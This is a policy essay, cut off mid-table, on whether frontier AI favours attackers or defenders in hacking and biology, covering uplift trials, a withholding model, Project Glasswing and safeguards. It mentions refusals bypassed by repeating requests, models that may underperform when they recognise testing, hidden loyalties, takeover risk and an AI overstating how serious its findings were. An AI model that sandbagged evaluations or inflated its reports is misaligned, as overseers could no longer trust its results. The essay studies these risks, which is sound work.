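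In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and he warns that extreme cases make bad policy. A steady past is weak evidence against a sudden change, but anyone who claims that AI is already creating a vulnerable world should be able to point to some sign of it. Bostrom regards it as an open question whether any technology of this kind exists, and doesn't claim that AI is already creating such a world.

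Bostrom's remedy is a more serious problem. To survive if nuclear weapons were easy to make, governments would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack while it was being prepared. He describes a wearable camera and microphone for every person, which would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. Whoever controlled that system would be well placed to seize power. Bostrom acknowledges serious downsides but barely discusses them.

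The thought experiment also gives limited support to withholding AI. Bostrom considers secrecy a stopgap at best, since others will make the same discovery. The delay could still be useful if people use it to build defences.

Most of the argument concerns individuals and small groups, and the balance between attack and defence can work differently between states. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model of two states in which a moderate advantage for attackers is worse than a large one, because with a moderate advantage the states need many weapons to deter each other and fight bigger wars when deterrence fails.

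### Many users and few attackers

A less extreme example shows why equal access can still increase harm. Suppose 100 million people can use a model, and one in a million of them wants to carry out a mass-casualty attack. Each of these 100 people tries once. The model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0.1% to 2%, unless defenders can use it to stop some of the attacks.

| Situation | Chance that each attempt succeeds | Successful attacks, on average | Chance of at least one |
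|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the model | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Everyone has it, but it doesn't help defenders | 2% | 2 | 87% |
| Everyone has it, and defenders stop half the attacks | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| Everyone has it, and defenders stop 95% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |

The 100 users who mean harm raise the risk, even though the other 99,999,900 mean none. To bring the risk back to its original level, defenders have to stop 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

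If the developer gave the model to only 1,000 people with the same mix of intentions, the chance that the group included an attacker would be about one in a thousand. Choosing the 1,000 carefully would reduce the chance further.

These numbers are invented. The real ones differ greatly between hacking and biology, the two fields in which people worry most about offense-dominant AI.

| Question | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
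|---|---|---|
| How many people want to use the capability? | Many, including criminals after money and government spies | Very few, though Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought biological weapons |
| How fast can people build and install a defence? | Often days or weeks for a fix, but much longer to reach every machine | Usually months or years for a vaccine, and for some diseases there is none |
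| Is one success catastrophic? | Usually not, though an attack on a power grid or hospital can kill | It could be, if the disease spreads |
| Do defenders need the same model? | Often, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether one wants to fix or exploit it | Less often, because masks, ventilation and disease monitoring don't require knowing how to make a pathogen |

### What AI can do in cyberattacks

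*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) traces how quickly AI has learned to hack. The language models most people used for security work in 2023 had limited skills. By early 2025, research prototypes could match junior penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The models released around November 2025 then raised one prototype's success rate by a factor of 16 to 25.

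In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. This is strong evidence of skill, although a real company may have staff watching for intruders. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and Happe and colleagues describe it as comparably capable. If so, withholding Mythos Preview may have delayed public access to some of these skills by only a few weeks. The ExploitBench scores of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest a delay of three months.

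Reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe attackers using AI mostly for ordinary work, such as gathering information, writing and debugging malicious software, and composing deceptive messages, and rarely to invent new kinds of attack. These reports cover only misuse that the companies noticed on their own services, so they provide little evidence about open-weights models.

AI has begun to carry out cyberattacks on its own. In July 2026 researchers documented JadePuffer, the first ransomware operation that a language model performed entirely by itself. (Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays.) Happe and colleagues also report that somebody used a freely available tool that hacked Thailand's finance ministry autonomously.

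### Why fixing a flaw can take longer than finding it

An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw on one unprotected machine, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything and install it on every machine. AI can help with most of these steps, but a hospital may still be unable to restart its equipment in the middle of the day to apply the fix.

A fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what has changed. Suppose this used to take them 30 days, while the slowest owners needed 20 days to install the fix, so everyone was protected in time. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, those owners are exposed for 19 days, even though they install fixes as fast as before.

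The delay is worst for organisations that can't rely on a large supplier. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Apple's or Google's spending on security partly protects their customers, but many organisations also run their own software and have to pay to defend it themselves. A model that finds flaws in that software is of limited use to an organisation with no programmer free to fix them.

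*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) suggests that a powerful tool for finding flaws may not be what defenders need most. In the case where attacks were cheapest, the defender in the paper's mathematical model did best by putting all its extra investment into responding to break-ins and none into finding more flaws. Its total costs were 4.10 units, compared with 6.57 for a defender who could invest only in finding flaws. These figures depend on the model's assumptions.

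Happe and colleagues conclude that AI hacking tools favour attackers in the short term but may eventually make good defence available to many more people. Their paper is an ethical analysis and doesn't measure the balance between attack and defence, but Garfinkel and Dafoe's calculation predicts the same pattern.

### Whether AI helps novices with biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together modelled the making of a virus. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

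Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before failing.

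Much of the difficulty was practical. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone. Models often gave wrong answers on the hardest planning task, and the AI group came to see them as less useful during the study.

The trial is reassuring about very large effects, but much less so about moderate ones. Because so few people finished the sequence, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, by the researchers' calculation. Moderate effects can matter when one success is catastrophic. In the earlier example, making each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed would raise the chance of at least one successful attack from 10% to 13%, and making each attempt 2.62 times as likely to succeed would raise that chance to 23%.

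The trial also cannot show what the models of late 2026 would do. Participants used models from mid-2025 after four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine. Better models, more practised users or tools that automate laboratory work could increase the effect. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project.

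### Newer assessments of biological risk

AI helps much more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital tasks relevant to biosecurity as novices with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. If so, trials with novices leave out some of the people whom AI would help most.

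*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares companies' safety tests. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models scored about 52% and human experts about 22%. In one evaluation, Mythos outperformed at least three-quarters of human experts. Anthropic has described that result as an early sign, but not sufficient evidence, of the capability covered by its higher biological threshold.

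That higher threshold concerns novel chemical or biological weapons, and the lower one concerns weapons that already exist. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published in September 2026, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in capability before it happened.

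Companies may treat a model as having reached a threshold even when tests have not shown the danger. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Tests can also miss a danger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a model may perform below its ability if it recognises that it is being tested.

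Developers have begun to measure the risk of releasing a model by comparing it with models that are already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether an early version of Beam helped a novice plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3 did. This is the right comparison for a release decision, but the trial is of little use for making one because it covered only one pathogen and its results were not statistically significant.

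The case for calling biological capabilities offense-dominant therefore rests more on weak defences than on evidence that AI has already made attacks easy. Pilz and colleagues point out that defenders with a very good AI for predicting proteins still might not find a cure for a toxic agent that an attacker designed with a weaker one.

### When equal access protects people

Wide access protects people best when one defender's success protects everybody. Suppose 1,000 of a model's users search a widely used program for a particular flaw, and each has a 1% chance of finding it before an attacker does. If their searches are independent, at least one of them will almost certainly find it first. If only 50 selected testers had the model, the chance would be about 40%. The benefit is smaller if the users all search the same way, and it reaches only the people who install the fix.

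Equal access also helps when attackers already have the capability. Happe and colleagues cite research suggesting that small models, which people can run on their own computers, now perform competitively at hacking. A criminal group with such a model loses little when a developer withholds a similar one, while a small hospital that follows the rules may have no tool for checking its own software. Release then mostly helps defenders, as long as the new model isn't much better than what the criminals have.

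Biology has fewer capabilities that help defenders without helping attackers, but they exist. An AI that helps a clinic recognise an unusual outbreak is of no use to somebody planning an attack, and the clinic's early warning also protects people who have never used the AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that blocking a model's knowledge of viruses to stop terrorists could also hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease. A developer that can separate these uses could release the outbreak-monitoring tool to everyone and still restrict help with making pathogens.

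## How restrictions and safeguards change the balance

A developer that withholds a model delays only the people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. A foreign intelligence agency may be able to steal the weights or use a rival's model, while a small hospital's IT department probably can't do either. Withholding the model could therefore delay the hospital longer than the agency that might attack it.

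### Who a restriction delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, obtain an adequate substitute at rate λ_S, and ordinary defenders at rate λ_D. Possible routes to a substitute include theft, distillation, buying access through intermediaries and using a foreign model. A rate of 0.95 a year means an average wait of 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05 years.

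Early access counts for more than later access, and the discount rate, ρ, sets how much more. At Commey's value of 0.35 a year, access in a year's time counts about 70% as much as access now. While the developer withholds the model, each group's total discounted access is

λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ))

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for adversaries (λ_S) and 0.70 for defenders (λ_D). Adversaries get 0.95 ÷ (0.35 × 1.30) = 2.09 discounted years of access, and defenders get 0.70 ÷ (0.35 × 1.05) = 1.90. Under this formula, the group with the higher rate always gets more access, so restriction gives adversaries an advantage exactly when λ_S exceeds λ_D. Here the advantage is about 0.18 discounted years.

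If the developer publishes the weights, everybody has access from the start, which is worth 1 ÷ 0.35 = 2.86. The table adds a third group, casual attackers, who would misuse a model that was easy to get but wouldn't bother to find a substitute.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Access if the developer withholds the model | Access if it publishes the weights | What publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
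| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 2.09 | 2.86 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary defenders | 1.43 years | 1.90 | 2.86 | 0.95 |
| Casual attackers | They never get one | 0 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

Publication helps defenders a little more than it helps sophisticated adversaries, but it helps casual attackers most. The best argument for a restriction may therefore be that it stops people with few resources, even if it barely slows a state.

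Commey chose these rates as illustrations and didn't estimate them from data, and other rates reverse the result. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, publication gives adversaries about 3.7 times as much extra capability as defenders, measured one year later. A capability that is much more useful for attack than for defence can also help adversaries more than defenders, even when adversaries would soon have found a substitute.

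### When a head start for defenders works

In a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model before the public does. Commey counts the window as a success only if they finish installing their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ ÷ (μ + λ_S) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ_S) × τ))

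The first part is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries given unlimited time. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ_S = 4) and the window lasts a year. The chance that defenders finish first and within the window is 0.5 ÷ 4.5 × (1 − exp(−4.5)), or 11%. An unlimited window would raise it only to one in nine (0.5 ÷ 4.5), or 11.1%.

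The table applies the formula to other cases. The deployment time of about five months and the substitution time of about 13 months are Commey's baseline values.

| Defenders' average time to install protection | Adversaries' average time to find a substitute | Success with a 3-month window | Success with a 12-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 42% | 70% |
| 5 months | 3 months | 31% | 38% |
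| 24 months | 13 months | 10% | 26% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 8% | 11% |

A longer window helps a lot when adversaries are slow and very little when they are fast. In the last row, helping defenders finish in five months would raise the chance from 11% to 38%, a far larger gain than a developer would get from postponing the public release.

### Which policy does best in the model

Commey compares four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time:

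- **Controlled access:** the developer keeps the model on its own computers and controls who uses it.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights at once, with default safeguards that skilled users can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes the weights at once without those safeguards.

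With the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does best, and safeguarded open weights come a close second. That length is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so it isn't a recommendation. Commey then tested 2,048 combinations of values for 13 of the inputs and counted how often each policy did best.

| Policy | Share of wins, main ranges | Share of wins, wider ranges |
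|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

A policy with a 43.6% share is best in 43.6% of the combinations Commey chose to test. Nobody knows how likely each combination is, so the share is not the probability that the policy is best. When Commey widened the ranges, controlled access went from a distant third to almost level with first place. With narrower ranges, its share fell to 7.7%.

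In this model, the case for controlled access depends more on how many casual attackers a release would create than on how quickly states can get around the restriction. Controlled access won 2.5% of the time when casual misuse was lowest and 38.2% when it was highest. It won 25.3% of the time when adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% when they were fastest.

The model has no separate policy for a hosted service that is open to everyone but has strong safeguards, which is how Anthropic released Fable. It treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, and assumes that each group finds one independently, although a single leak could supply everyone at once. It also assumes that the selected defenders never leak the AI model and that their fixes work.

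The model's largest omission is what the developer does with its own AI. The model includes surveillance, unfair exclusion and political capture only as parts of a combined term, which the baseline sets to zero. It has no term for an AI with its own goals. It can therefore help compare policies on misuse, but it can't determine whether withholding an AI concentrates power or makes a takeover easier.

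### How far behind the substitutes are

The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread to everyone, because society can use that time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the buffer for hacking by comparing open-weight models with earlier closed ones. It puts the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

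GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar lag of four to eight months across AI abilities in general.

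The lag may be longer for the skills that caused the most alarm in 2026. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. When AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, it was the best open-weight model they had seen at hacking but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reported.

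A lag between release dates gives only a rough idea of the waiting time in Commey's model. Some adversaries may steal a model before any open one catches up, and others can't use an open model on the day it appears. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running Kimi K3, which most small organisations don't have. If adversaries needed five and a half months on average and defenders five, a year-long window would succeed 53% of the time, and a three-month one 37%.

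Once an open model catches up, it may also be cheaper to use. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

Some open models may have caught up partly by training on stronger models' outputs. The Decoder suggests that this might explain why Kimi K3 is weak at exploiting software flaws. A plausible reason is that if a hosted model helps with ordinary programming but refuses to build exploits, training on its outputs passes on programming skills more readily than exploit-building skills. If so, safeguards on a public model also slow the spread of dangerous skills to models trained on its outputs.

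Buffers tend to shrink for any fixed level of capability. Bernardi and colleagues note that the computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, training runs at 29 organisations had used more computing than GPT-3's. A rule aimed at a fixed capability would eventually have to cover very many small developers, so a delay is most useful if people use it to build defences that will still work after it ends.

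### What Project Glasswing achieved

Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of giving defenders access to advanced AI before the public. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The project's partners had Mythos Preview for 63 days before the public got Fable 5, and for 93 days before the public got OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.6 Sol.

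By late May, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The window seems to have worked well for Mozilla.

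The other partners' results are harder to judge. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports a survey in which partners counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but only some partners took part, and fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

More public information is available about open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers by May 22 and knew of 97 patches, or 6%. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

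Critics use a much lower figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, or about 0.6%. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, took this count from Anthropic's public ledger, which details individual findings. The ledger's count has fallen further behind the dashboard's. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted in September that the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. Over the next two months, the dashboard's count rose by 208 and the ledger's by 15.

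The ledger probably understates the number of fixes, since Anthropic publishes details only after a disclosure period. The 37,966 findings also include thousands that nobody had yet checked or reported, which maintainers couldn't be expected to fix. The 12% figure is therefore a fairer measure of how maintainers responded, though only 0.6% of what the AI found has led to a publicly documented fix. Neither figure is evidence that the window protected most open-source software before the public got comparable models.

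Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that outsiders can't check the data because Anthropic won't release the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers had substitutes from the beginning and the window delayed few of them. Anthropic agrees that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but maintains that they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

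### Why so few fixes followed

Finding flaws had become much faster than checking and fixing them. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that by October the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic then launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all its findings.

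This moved much of the checking to the people with the least time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. By early November he had assessed 25, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low-severity flaws. The AI also tended to exaggerate how serious its findings were. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Garrity found that Claude called 91.5% serious, while the maintainers called 51.3% serious.

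Companies fixing their own code patched flaws faster than open-source maintainers did, even with a weaker model. According to Anthropic, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times the number of known open-source patches after seven months of Glasswing. Many of the flaws the companies patched may have been minor or easy to fix. But the comparison suggests that an organisation's ability to fix flaws mattered more than having the best model, and that paying maintainers might have done more good than another month of exclusive access.

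Attackers have exploited few of the flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two. The window may have given defenders time to fix the others first, but attackers may also have had no use for them. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI had discovered, which Todd describes as roughly the normal rate for all flaws.

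### Who was left out

Glasswing favoured organisations that maintain important software and could meet Anthropic's security requirements. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that these requirements still applied when the programme grew fourfold in June. The requirements reduce the risk of theft, but they also exclude organisations with poor security, which may need help most.

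The rules about sharing results caused a separate problem. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive in May that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed its rules to let partners share important findings outside the programme. This was an easy improvement, because a small organisation can act on a warning without having the model.

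In August, Anthropic let more people use the results of Mythos 5 without using the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches, but doesn't let the customer ask the model to write an exploit. The service is safest if customers scan only code they own, since a list of flaws in somebody else's software could help an attacker. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

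In October, Anthropic merged its schemes into three levels of access, which Todd describes. In a test of complex attacks, Anthropic ran each version 50 times or reported how consistently it refused.

| Level | Who can apply | Result in the attack test |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Anyone | Blocked at the first request every time |
| Defense Access | Hospitals, utilities, small security firms, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Blocked in 46 of 50 attempts |
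| Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems with permission | Never blocked, and completed 34 of 50 attempts |
| Specialized Access | Approved testers of systems such as power grids and aircraft | Fewest blocks (no test result reported) |

This includes many of the defenders whom Glasswing left out at first. A newcomer with no record of reporting flaws may still find it hard to qualify, and Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government. A hospital may also hesitate to let Anthropic keep details of its unpatched systems, which every level initially required.

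### What each safeguard protects against

Restricting access to a model is one of several ways to reduce harm. The others address different dangers, and some still work after a developer publishes the weights.

| Measure | Main danger it addresses | Does it work with open weights? | Effect on the internal-public gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and account checks | Misuse by customers | Barely | Widens it for the blocked tasks |
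| Filtering dangerous training data | Misuse, especially in biology | Better than refusals | None, if the company also uses the filtered model |
| Screening DNA orders | Biological attacks | Yes | None |
| Labelling AI content | Fake pictures and hidden authorship | Only if users keep the labels | None |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Takeover by people who secretly control the AI | Yes, if auditors finish before release | Little, apart from the delay |
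| Limits on internal use | Takeover from inside the company | Yes, until release | Narrows it |

### Refusals and account checks

The October test shows that hosted safeguards can block a particular kind of request very reliably, though a determined attacker may get around them, as Amazon's researchers did in June. Account checks work less well against someone using a stolen or false identity.

These safeguards do little for open weights. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, but repeating the request a few times got around the refusals. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objection, according to The Decoder. Removable safeguards may still be worth having, because they can deter casual attackers who don't know how to remove them. Commey compares the misuse they prevent with the defensive work they obstruct. The baseline assumes that they stop 62% of casual misuse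 and make defenders 13% less effective, but nobody has measured either figure.

Safeguards can seriously hinder defenders. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff tried to use leading hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models as the main cause of the attack. That model had weaker safeguards than public models like those that had refused to help the defenders.

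This was a single incident, and Commey points out that nobody compared the models under the same conditions. But the incident supports Hugging Face's recommendation that organisations keep a tested model of their own for emergencies. Developers could also offer an emergency mode to hospitals or power companies that had proved their identity beforehand. That would give attackers a reason to steal those organisations' passwords, so developers would need to record and review every use.

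### Filtering training data and screening DNA orders

Developers can leave dangerous material, such as detailed methods for making pathogens more harmful, out of a model's training data to try to keep the model from learning it. An attacker who downloads the filtered model then has to teach it the missing material. This is harder than undoing refusals, which only stop a model from sharing information it has learned. Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, a method called unlearning. Bernardi and colleagues describe it as harder to reverse than many other safeguards.

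Filtering training data hinders students and scientists, and the developer can't restore the missing knowledge for approved users by changing a setting. A developer can omit a few thousand papers on pathogens and still have a good general model, but it can hardly remove material on hacking without damaging the model's ability to program. Filtering also can't stop a user from giving the model a dangerous paper and asking for help with it.

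Screening DNA orders works at a later stage. Many plans for making a virus involve ordering pieces of DNA from a company, which can check whether the sequence matches a known pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to order it. The check works just as well if the customer used an open-weight model. Bernardi and colleagues would class this as an "avoidance" measure, because it makes a harmful use of AI more difficult without changing the AI.

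In the earlier example of 100 attempted mass-casualty attacks, the model raised the chance of at least one success from 10% to 87%. If screening stopped 80 of the attempts, that chance would fall to 33%, still more than three times the original level.

Screening works only on the orders and sequences it covers. An attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't check, divide an order among several suppliers, or use a method that doesn't require ordered DNA. AI might also help design a harmful sequence that resembles nothing on the screening list. Screening causes delays and paperwork for legitimate laboratories, but they are a small group, whereas an AI model's refusals can affect anybody who asks a biology question.

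### Labelling AI content

A developer can attach a record of origin to the pictures and text its model produces, or hide a pattern in them that software can detect. Either method helps people check whether a photograph of an explosion is real, and could help a social network find groups of fake accounts.

Labels are much less effective against persuasion, which can work even when people know they are talking to an AI. Readers can learn from a label who wrote an argument, but not whether the argument leaves anything out.

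People running covert campaigns also have a strong reason to remove labels or use an open model that doesn't add them. If only honest users label their work, readers may start to trust unlabelled material more than they should. Labels are therefore most useful for proving that something is authentic, for instance when a news agency marks its own photographs.

### Audits and limits on internal use

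Since auditors rarely find hidden loyalties without seeing the training data, a serious audit requires the company to show outsiders some of its most valuable secrets. The auditors also have to repeat the work whenever anyone retrains the model, such as when an army adapts it for its own use.

An audit just before public release may also come too late for the company's next model. If the AI has already helped build that model, the auditors need to examine it too.

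Limits on internal use address this problem more directly. A company could restrict which tasks the AI performs, require people to approve changes to training, or wait before using a new model to build the next one. Amodei's suggested wait of 60 to 90 days would give staff and outside assessors time to look for faults. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations of models a year, however fast its AI worked.

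Limits on a company's internal use of its models slow its work, including safety research, because researchers use the same models to look for faults. A company that accepts such limits alone may also lose its lead to a less careful rival. A legal limit would avoid this within one country, but inspectors would need access to the company's internal systems to enforce it, because outsiders cannot see whether staff are using a model.

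### When a safeguard widens the internal-public gap

Safeguards against misuse can increase a company's advantage over everybody else. In the October test, the public model completed no attacks because it refused at the first request. The same kind of model without safeguards succeeded 34 times out of 50. The gap between what the company and the public can do on this task is therefore 68 percentage points, even though the public has had access to a closely related model since June.

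Most people should probably not have that capability, so this gap may be worth accepting. But safeguards also block some defensive work and safety research, which the company's own staff can do without applying for permission.

Safeguards can also widen the gap because they take time to build. In May, Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release of Mythos-class models, and in June it explained that such safeguards were hard to make both strong and precise. Meanwhile, its staff kept using the model. If a company's internal models improve by 10 points a month on some scale and the safeguards take three months, the public receives a model 30 points behind the one the company is using by then. Without the delay, the public would have received the same model when it was new, along with its dangers.

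Compared with no release, however, a release with safeguards narrows the gap for most purposes, including the scientific research tasks on which Fable nearly matches Mythos. Whether safeguards spread or concentrate capability therefore depends on what the company would have done without them.

A developer can reduce misuse without gaining as much advantage for itself. It can give auditors, courts and safety researchers the less restricted version, and let small organisations receive patches from a model they can't query directly. If it filters dangerous biology out of its training data, it can use the filtered model internally too. If the law required the developer, like the public, to wait until a model's safeguards were ready, and so delayed its use in building the next model, the developer would have a strong reason to finish them quickly.

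## How the overall case has been weighed

Few people have tried to measure the benefits and harms of release in the same terms. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, did so in 2025 for open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model gave such help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Opus 4 was a hosted model with safeguards, but Greenblatt asked what would happen if anyone could download a model with that ability.

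### The estimated deaths

Greenblatt guessed that open release would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if nobody published such models and hosted ones had strong safeguards. Most of that average comes from a small chance of an enormous disaster. Covid-19 killed around 30 million people, by his figure, and he thought open release would raise the chance of a pandemic like it by somewhat more than 0.1% a year.

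These numbers don't quite match. An added risk of 0.1% a year gives 0.001 × 30 million = 30,000 deaths. To reach 100,000, either the added risk must be about 0.33% or the average pandemic must kill 100 million people, more than Covid-19 did. Greenblatt expects a few attacks to do far more damage than the rest, and thinks one widely reported attack might inspire others, as mass shootings have. So 100,000 is defensible as a rough guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of three. He says the estimate depends heavily on how many people who want to attempt bioterrorism are even slightly competent.

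One commenter compared the estimate of 100,000 deaths a year with history. Epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year between 1900 and 2023, which would be about 2.4 million people a year today. Another 100,000 would add 4%. The estimate looks modest by comparison, but this doesn't test it, because data on natural outbreaks don't measure how many people want to start one. Greenblatt replied that there were more formal models based on expert surveys, but nobody had published them yet.

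Given the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 may not have reached the level Greenblatt had in mind, though later models may have.

Greenblatt also valued each death at $1 million to $10 million, which gives a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that cost, open weights would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% to economic output, beyond what the same models would add as hosted services. He doubts they would, so if nothing else mattered, he would call the release harmful.

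### How takeover risk can outweigh them

Greenblatt's view of later, much more powerful AI changes the answer. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average, through takeover and other causes. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is 1.64 billion expected deaths. The 100,000 deaths from one year of open release equal about 0.006% of that number. Release would therefore prevent as many deaths as it causes if it lowered the expected toll from 20% of humanity to 19.9988%.

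Greenblatt gives two possible benefits of open models. Safety researchers outside AI companies can retrain an open model however they like, use a version that never refuses, and examine its internal workings, which hosted services rarely allow. Open models also show more people what AI can do, which might lead them to act sooner against takeover by AI systems or by people using them.

A 0.006% cut in the danger would offset one year's deaths. If all safety research outside the companies reduced the danger by 1% over the next few years, open models of this kind would have to account for only about 1/160 of that reduction to achieve this. If they stayed in use for five years and killed the same number each year, they would have to account for about 1/33.

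But the calculation works this way only for somebody who expects advanced AI to kill a great many people.

| Share of humanity that advanced AI is expected to kill | Expected deaths | Relative cut that offsets one year of open release |
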